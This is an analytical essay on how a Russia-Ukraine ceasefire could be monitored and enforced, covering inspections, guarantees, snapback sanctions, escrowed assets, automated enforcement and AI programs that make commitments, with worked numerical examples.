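In its *Paris Declaration* of 6 January 2026, the Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European countries that support Ukraine, promised a "continuous, reliable ceasefire monitoring system" under proposed American leadership. The declaration would also create a Special Commission to address breaches, attribute responsibility and determine remedies, according to the text in Ukrinform's *Security guarantees for Ukraine*. Officials said the monitoring would probably rely on drones, sensors and satellites instead of troops, according to KSL's *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies*, a Reuters story.

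The American part of the plan was uncertain from the start. US envoys attended the summit, but *The Paris Declaration*, from another Polish institute, OSW, notes that the United States did not sign. KSL adds that the details of the US role were weaker than in an earlier draft. A version of the Coalition of the Willing's text on the Polish government's website omits the word "proposed" and states that the United States will lead the system.

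The Special Commission's membership is also unclear. OSW says it would consist of coalition representatives, while the declaration says only that the coalition will be represented. A commission made up entirely of Ukraine's supporters would have little chance of convincing Russia. It might convince Western governments, which could be enough if they were the ones imposing penalties.

Any role for AI in these plans is an assumption. Neither the declaration's monitoring clause nor the accounts by KSL and DW's *US balks as UK, France pledge troops to postwar Ukraine* (2026) mention AI. CSIS doesn't mention it either when it recommends combining satellites, drones, ground sensors and shared real-time data under a trusted international body. RAND researchers studying how to design a ceasefire for this war recommend a robust remote-sensing system, demilitarised zones and ways to resolve disputes.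 A front of more than 1,000 kilometres would probably produce far more data than people could review, so monitors would have good reason to use AI, although its documented uses in Ukraine are for fighting.

On 27 October 2026, Russia and Ukraine began a small truce around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town near Kherson, so that aid could get in and civilians could leave. Fighting continued elsewhere. The White House estimated that 1,700 to 2,000 people remained in the town, down from about 24,000 before the war (Pedler, 2026, *Ukraine vows to honor Melania Trump ceasefire as it comes into force*). On 6 November, Ukrainian officials said they hoped the truce could be a model for wider de-escalation (Raufoglu, *Ukraine Hopes Oleshky Can Serve As Model For Wider Truce*).

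The next day the Russian news site Life.ru reported a statement by Davyd Arakhamia, who leads the Servant of the People faction in Ukraine's parliament. He said Russia, Ukraine and the United States had drawn up a document on how to monitor a ceasefire and record violations. Ukraine planned to test the arrangement during another humanitarian mission, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, the two sides nevertheless made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term guarantees, though they agreed on a large exchange of prisoners (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026). *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare for another round, which still had no date. On 7 December the Kremlin said that there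 were no plans for new three-way talks before the end of the year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled.

If Arakhamia's account is right, the three countries worked out how to monitor a ceasefire before Russia and Ukraine had agreed to one. That suggests disagreement about monitoring the front is not the main thing keeping this war going.

### Inspections that could help an attacker

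Monitors on a front line mostly see what the two armies can already see of each other. To check whether one side is rearming, they would have to look inside its factories, depots and training grounds, where it has much more to hide. An inspector who sees enough of a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control agreements.

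In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can watch from outside or, if the first state agrees, from inside. Under a deal, detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, but inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack.

Suppose B would gain 20 by secretly rearming during a truce, but lose 30 if A caught it. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent, because at 40 per cent the expected gain from rearming (0.6 × 20) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 30). From outside, A would detect rearmament only 20 per cent of the time, so B has to admit inspectors. Peace is worth 60 to A and war is worth 50, but what the inspectors learn makes war more attractive. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection add 4 to the value of war for A, war is worth 58 when detection reaches 40 per cent, and the truce can hold. If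 they add 6, war is worth 62 and A will attack, so no level of inspection would both deter B from rearming and keep A from attacking.

False alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because B might be punished even if it complied. Coe and Vaynman note this but leave false alarms out of their model. If a compliant B had a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly accused and losing 30, detection would have to reach 46 per cent before compliance was worthwhile. In the milder case above, war would then be worth 60.4 to A, so adding false alarms would be enough to rule out a deal.

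If inspections revealed nothing except whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately see B start to arm and could respond as it would have without a deal. Under a ceasefire, A may be less able to respond, because it might already have given up ground or sent soldiers home.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness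 of the cupboard". Countries at war would have even more reason to worry about what inspectors might see.

AI could ease the trade-off by helping a state see more from outside. If better analysis of satellite images raised A's chance of detecting rearmament from 20 to 40 per cent, the truce in the example would need no inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites had a similar effect in the Cold War, making possible the SALT I agreement on nuclear arms after comparable talks had failed in 1964. But AI might also extract more military secrets from each inspection, for example by estimating a factory's output from the background of a photograph. That would make B less willing to admit inspectors.

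### Limits on AI weapons and on what inspectors learn

Negotiators might also want to limit AI weapons themselves. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because checks would expose secrets. The argument builds on their *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which examines technologies with both civilian and military uses.

They contrast AI with nuclear power, where an inspector at a plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. An inspector checking an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. AI also makes it easier to turn civilian equipment into weapons. A network of drones that monitors crops could switch to reconnaissance or strikes with minor changes, perhaps within hours, so B could pass an inspection and install different software later the same day.

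Limits on software are hard to verify, but a ceasefire can often limit what weapons do instead. Monitors can check whether armed drones are flying within 20 kilometres of the ceasefire line without knowing whether a person or a program is steering them. An agreement that allowed remotely piloted drones but banned autonomous ones would be much harder to verify.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise by giving it distinct hardware, separate networks or technical watermarks. They want leading states and companies to enforce these standards through an "AI cartel". They see an encouraging precedent in the Cold War, when the superpowers put long-range missiles in hardened underground silos and kept civilian space rockets above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart. But their proposal concerns rivals at peace, and a state that expected to return to war could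 leave the watermark off.

Other proposals try to limit what inspectors learn. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. In later talks it proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The resulting treaty allowed some violations to go unseen, but both sides judged that it revealed enough.

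Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that would have full access but report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. That trust can be hard to earn. For example, the United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq.

An AI system could in theory analyse video from inside B's depots, report only whether the number of missile launchers was above the agreed limit, and then delete the video. B would need to believe that nothing leaked, and A would need to believe that B had not supplied old footage. Protecting B's secrets in this way would also make it easier for B to deny a reported violation, because A would have no images to show a commission or its allies.

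## Making promises of peace enforceable

Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks an agreement. Even if a monitor proves that one side has broken a truce, that side loses nothing unless somebody acts on the finding. States can try to arrange the penalty in advance through a commitment device, which makes breaking a promise either impossible or damaging to whoever breaks it. But whoever has to impose the penalty may prefer not to when the time comes.

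### Why detection alone does not deter

In the earlier inspection example, B gained 20 by secretly rearming but always suffered a punishment of 50 when A caught it, for a net loss of 30. Suppose instead that punishment depends on A's allies, who act on what monitors find with probability *r*. If the monitors detect 95 per cent of cheating, B's expected loss from punishment is 0.95 × *r* × 50, which matches the gain of 20 only if *r* is at least about 0.42.

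Even perfect detection would lower this figure only to 0.40. If the allies would respond in just 30 per cent of cases, B would expect a punishment of no more than 15 however good the monitoring was, so it would cheat.

A harsher punishment helps in principle. If B would lose 100, a 21 per cent chance of a response would be enough to deter it. But harsher punishments usually hurt the punisher more too. Suppose an ally would lose 15 by responding, and values its reputation for keeping promises at 10. It can readily promise to punish B while it expects never to have to act. Once B has cheated, though, the ally does better by doing nothing. B can predict this, so the commitment problem has moved from B to the ally.

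B can also cheat in steps too small to seem worth punishing. Suppose it gains 2 by moving one artillery battery forward, and the allies would impose the full punishment of 50 for such a breach only 2 per cent of the time. B expects to lose about 1, so it moves the battery, and after ten moves it has gained 20. If the allies instead imposed a penalty of 5 for half of all detected breaches, B would expect to lose about 2.4 per move, which is more than it gains and so enough to deter it.

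Commitment devices differ in who can stop them at the last moment and in what they cost whoever has to use them:

| Device | Who can stop it | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee by other states | Each guarantor's leaders, and often its legislature | Possibly a war |
| Foreign troops | The governments that sent them | Casualties, and possibly a war |
| Sanctions that return by default | Whoever has to trigger them, and states that decline to apply them | Lost trade |
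| Assets in escrow | The holder, and the courts and government above it | Very little |
| Military response delegated to machines | The owner, if it keeps an override, and the system's suppliers | Possibly a war, including one started by mistake |

### Guarantees and troops

After a meeting in Berlin on 19 November 2026, the leaders of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine outlined possible guarantees for Ukraine in the Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026). These could include a legally binding commitment "to take measures to restore peace and security" after a future Russian attack, "subject to national procedures". Such measures need not include force, and national procedures may let a parliament refuse to act. NATO's Article 5 also leaves room for discretion, since it commits each member to whatever action that member thinks necessary. NATO's promise must therefore get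 some of its credibility from something other than its legal wording.

The American part is less certain. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and envoy, has indicated that any American guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used (Zoria, 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*). Kyiv had not yet seen a written commitment. Ukrinform reports that Kushner also said Trump would have to be convinced the guarantee clearly served American interests.

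A guarantee that works is unlikely to be used, because it deters the attack. But a government that signs one only because it doesn't expect to act may not act if an attack comes. Approval by Congress would probably make a response more likely, since a later president would find it harder to disown the promise, but it wouldn't force anyone to fight.

Russia would also have to accept the arrangement if it were part of a negotiated peace. Kushner claimed that Moscow was comfortable with the idea, but DeCamp's *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had ruled out any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. If Russia will sign only a guarantee that it expects nobody to honour, any guarantee the two sides can agree on won't work. But Russia would lose relatively little by accepting a strong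 guarantee if it had no plans to attack again, so its consent would give Ukraine some evidence that it had no such plans.

Stationing troops in the country it protects can make a guarantor more likely to respond to an attack, because its own soldiers are at risk. The planned European force for Ukraine could return fire if Russian forces attacked it, but would deploy away from the front line, according to UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Russia could therefore attack Ukrainian positions without hitting European soldiers. Suppose the guarantors would respond to 25 per cent of attacks that missed their troops and 60 per cent of those that hit them. If half of attacks would hit the troops, the likelihood of a response is 42.5 per cent, barely enough to deter B in the example.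 Moving the force closer to the front would raise that likelihood, but also the risk that an accident would draw the guarantors into a war.

### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers contained the best-known attempt to make punishment the default. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the agreement could notify the Council of serious non-compliance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but under this rule, known as snapback, a single permanent member could restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

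Changing the default makes a large difference. This example leaves out the ten elected members and assumes that each of the five permanent members is 80 per cent likely to favour punishing a real violation, independently of the others. All five would favour it only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), too seldom to deter B. Under snapback, only one needs to favour it, and at least one almost certainly would. But snapback also makes abuse easier. If each member were 10 per cent likely to want the sanctions back even though B had complied, at least one would want them 41 per cent of the time. B would still do better by complying than by cheating, but it would lose about 20 on average while complying, and might therefore refuse the agreement.

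The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still observing the nuclear limits. Snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, gave Iran no remedy because it could be used only against Iran. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Security Council members objected that it had left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power expired and after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Council did not extend sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

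The 30-day clock worked as designed, but nobody started it for six years. Snapback stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, but it did not make either country apply them. It is less clear that snapback failed to deter Iran. American sanctions had already removed much of the deal's economic benefit, so the threat to withdraw relief was weaker and Iran had less to lose by breaking the deal.

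The European Union is developing a similar mechanism for Russia. It would lift sanctions gradually as Russia complies and restore them at once after a violation, as Nowakowsky (2026) reports in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, citing Politico. The EU would first require agreements on territory and on Ukraine's security. RBC's *Die Welt узнала о трех условиях ЕС для снятия санкций с России* (2026), a Russian account of a German newspaper report, also lists Western troops in Ukraine as a condition. Russia has not agreed to talks that include the Europeans.

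How the EU would decide to restore sanctions may matter more than how fast it could do so. EU governments normally have to adopt sanctions unanimously. If each of the 27 independently had a 97 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be only 44 per cent, just above the 42 per cent threshold. If sanctions instead returned unless all 27 voted to keep them off, any one government could restore them. Neither Nowakowsky nor Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss lifting sanctions on Russia* (2026) describes the voting rule or names who would judge whether Russia had broken the terms.

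Another drawback of gradual relief is that the EU can take back only what it has given. Suppose relief worth 50 arrives in five yearly steps of 10. If Russia cheated after the first step, it would lose 10 at once. It would count the other 40 as a loss only if it had expected to get them, and after what happened to Iran, it might not have.

The EU also controls only part of the sanctions pressure. Meduza reports that Europe and the United States have yet to agree on sanctions, and that Washington has already eased some. If 20 of the 50 points of punishment depended on American sanctions that stayed lifted, the remaining 30 would deter only if the Europeans were at least 70 per cent likely to respond.

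### Assets in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it under conditions both sides agreed to beforehand. A deposit that B gets back for keeping the peace is what Patell and Guest call a reducible cost.

The holder gives up very little by handing over a forfeited deposit, so it should be more willing to act than an ally that would have to fight. If the holder paid out in 90 per cent of detected cases, a deposit of about 23 would offset B's gain of 20. But returning the money too early would remove this deterrent. If B deposited 50 and got back 10 a year, only 20 would remain after three years, and B would expect to lose 17 by cheating, which is less than it would gain.

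If the forfeited deposit goes to the victim, A could stage a violation to collect it. The agreement could instead send forfeited deposits to a third party, such as a mine-clearing fund. A would then have no reason to fake a violation, but it would also get no compensation for a real one.

The Russian state assets that Western governments have frozen are not yet a deposit of this kind. In the Berlin statement, the leaders said the assets would stay immobilised until Russia ended the war and compensated Ukraine. That gives Russia a reason to settle, but little reason to keep the settlement unless it expects to get some of the money back. If Russia thought Western holders would never return the money, it would consider the money already lost, and the threat to keep it would not deter Russia from breaking the settlement.

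### Faster judgements and automated force

AI could help most directly by shortening the time between a violation and a response. The two sides might agree on a set of sensors and a rule, such as a ban on keeping more than 20 armoured vehicles within ten kilometres of the line for six hours. Software would count the vehicles and report any breach to a bank or sanctions authority, which would act on it.

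Speed matters because B often gains more the longer it goes unpunished. Suppose B's gain of 20 builds up at 1 a day, and a response on the fifth day would stop it at 5. If the allies respond, B ends up with 5 − 50 = −45 instead of −30. A 32 per cent chance of a response is then enough to deter B, down from 42 per cent. Faster fact-finding helps only if fact-finding is what delays the response. International inspectors had reported Iran's breaches for years, so a faster judgement would have changed little.

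Applying a fixed rule to a machine's count would be safer than asking a language model whether one side had broken the truce. Jensen and colleagues found that models often answer the same question differently when asked again, and an arbitrator should be consistent. A published rule has the opposite fault of being too predictable, so B will know it can safely keep 19 vehicles near the line.

A state could go further and let machines carry out the military response. The Soviet Union developed a system known as the dead hand, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes as a fast, automated way of launching nuclear weapons. The equivalent for enforcing a ceasefire might be drones programmed to strike any armoured column that crossed the ceasefire line.

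In 2023 CSIS ran two war games in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security responded to a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival had adopted AI and the other did not. The two groups' strategies in the opening crisis showed no statistically significant difference, though a moderate effect could easily have been missed with so few players. Players worried that a highly automated rival might be unable to tell whether extra surveillance was a show of resolve or a step towards war. CSIS also warns that attacking a rival's sensors and networks could blind it and set off a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically.

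CSIS gives a reason to expect machines to be slow to predict a war. Wars are rare, so a system trained on past events should rate war as unlikely and not treat increased surveillance as a sign of one. This should make false alarms less likely, but it could also make the system miss the start of a real attack.

Even a very reliable trigger becomes dangerous if it runs every day. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly finding a major violation on any given day, it has a 31 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a year. If each side has such a system, the chance of at least one false finding in a year is 52 per cent, and the first mistaken strike would be a real violation that triggers the other side's system. An officer with time to cancel 95 per cent of false triggers would cut the risk from one system to 1.8 per cent a year.

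A forger could also restart a war if an automated device accepted fake evidence as proof. According to Meduza, Russian officials have justified keeping Europeans out of the peace talks by citing a fake transcript of a conversation between President Macron of France and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham.

Someone other than the owner may be able to switch the device off. If an automated response ran over a company's network, for example, that company could block it. UNITED24 Media reports that in October 2026, restrictions on Starshield, the government version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, forced Ukraine to cancel or curtail some drone operations. The restrictions have since ended, but the planners of the European force intend to avoid depending on American systems.

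### Programs that read each other

The devices described so far rely on punishing B after it breaks a promise. Software might let B show in advance that it will keep its promise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied an idealised version of this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

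Suppose A and B have signed a truce, and each can comply or secretly rearm. If both comply, each gets 30. If one rearms alone, it gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If both rearm, each gets 10. Each does better by rearming, whatever the other does, so without enforcement both rearm and get 10.

Now suppose both sides hand over the same program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, comply; otherwise, rearm." The texts match, so both comply and each gets 30. If B substitutes a program that rearms, A's program detects the difference and rearms too, which leaves B with 10. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The two sides need no court or guarantor, because each program already contains the response to a violation.

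Requiring the programs' text to match exactly is fragile, because a stray comma would end the truce and two armies are unlikely to use identical software. A program could instead try to prove what the other will do. If each ran the other instead, A's program would run B's, which would run A's again, and neither would finish. Such programs could also enforce an unfair deal, such as one in which A always complies and B rearms half of the time. That gives A 15 and B 40, and A still does better than the 10 it would get if both rearmed.

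For such a program to bind a real state, several things would have to be true:

1. A can work out from the program what it will do. This is feasible for a page of rules, but no one can yet do it reliably for a large neural network.
2. The program A inspected is the one B is using. Some computer chips can already produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, but this proves nothing about chips A hasn't seen.
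3. B's leaders cannot override the program, replace it or cut its power.
4. The program controls everything B could use to break the promise. If it runs B's drones while generals command 50,000 soldiers, the promise covers only the drones.
5. The data it receives are genuine, so B can't keep it peaceful towards A on paper by feeding it false reports about its own forces.
6. A cannot use what it reads to plan an attack. This is the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, applied to code.

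The third and fourth conditions look the hardest to meet. A government would have to give up control of its army to a machine and then prove that it had kept nothing back. It might settle for an override that worked slowly and in public. If B needed 30 days and a visible dismantling of equipment to replace its program, A would have 30 days' warning. That could be enough to make the promise useful, even though B could still break it.

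### Commitments that clash

Even if all of these conditions held, two states that could make perfectly credible commitments could still end up at war by committing to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni (2026) examines this danger in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. In the model, two AI agents first decide which commitments to make, and when. Each can commit to a program or just to limits on the program it will later choose, such as never accepting less than half. Once both know each other's programs, they bargain. They then either split the resource or, if they have locked in incompatible demands, such as 50 and 70 per cent, carry out their plans for disagreement, which may include fighting.

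This could happen in a war with the original numbers. Both states prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 75 to fighting, and if both were flexible they would settle on the midpoint, 62.5. Suppose A can instead commit to taking at least 70, and B to keeping at least 45, before either sees what the other has done. If only one commits, the other gives way, because A would rather have 55 than fight for 50, and B would rather have 30 than fight for 25. If both commit, their demands add up to 115 when there is only 100 to divide, so they have to fight. A does better to commit whenever it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 60 per cent, and the same holds for B. If each puts that chance at 50 per cent, both commit and war is certain.

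In this example, neither state has secrets, and each can trust the other to keep its commitments. DiGiovanni likewise assumes no private information in Fearon's sense and fully credible commitments. War can still follow from the power to commit, even though the two standard obstacles to peace are absent. The model allows agents to misjudge each other's commitments and fail to reach an equilibrium, which seems right for governments using a new technology for the first time. It leaves out reputation and the choices of the people who build the AI, either of which might restrain the agents.

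Letting the two sides watch each other would only partly help. If A saw that B had already committed, A would give way, so B would gain by committing first and making sure that A knew. A might then refuse to look, to remove B's reason to rush. DiGiovanni describes an agent closing its information channel for this reason, and warns that the other agent may do the same.

Conditional commitments are a more promising answer. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A program less likely to lead to war could keep its demand separate from a rule for renegotiating it. Suppose A's and B's programs both split the territory at 62.5 if their demands conflict. Each side can then make its higher demand without risking war, and each ends up 12.5 better off than if they had fought. But they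 still have to agree on this fallback in advance, and A could try to commit to a fallback of 68, so the dispute might just shift from the territory to the fallback.

### Automatic response and human discretion

If the response is automatic, a guarantor doesn't have to decide whether to keep its word when doing so would hurt it. B then gains nothing by threatening the guarantor, splitting its allies or waiting for a friendlier government to take office. The history of snapback on Iran supports this argument, because the automatic part of the procedure took 30 days and the part that depended on a decision took years.

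Unlike an automatic trigger, people can find out why a shell landed on the wrong side of the line, accept an apology, or respond to something the treaty's drafters never imagined. The monitors Fortna studied may have done most of their good by calming local commanders after skirmishes, and a machine that punished every skirmish would have made that impossible. Punishment also doesn't have to be certain to deter. If leaders declined to act on half of all genuine findings, B's expected punishment would still be 23.75, more than its gain of 20.

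So the case for automation is strong only where people would otherwise respond too rarely, and it is much stronger for money than for force. A bank can return a deposit it took by mistake, and a government can lift sanctions, but no one can undo an air strike. A penalty can also be smaller if it is certain to follow detection. At 95 per cent detection, an automatic penalty of just over 21 deters B as well as a punishment of 50 that the allies would impose 42 per cent of the time. Negotiators could therefore make modest financial penalties automatic and let people decide whether to use force.

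This division would work less well against a full invasion. If B stood to gain 60 by seizing a province, the automatic penalty would have to exceed 63, and few states would put that much at risk in advance. A would still depend on its own army and on allies who could decide not to come.
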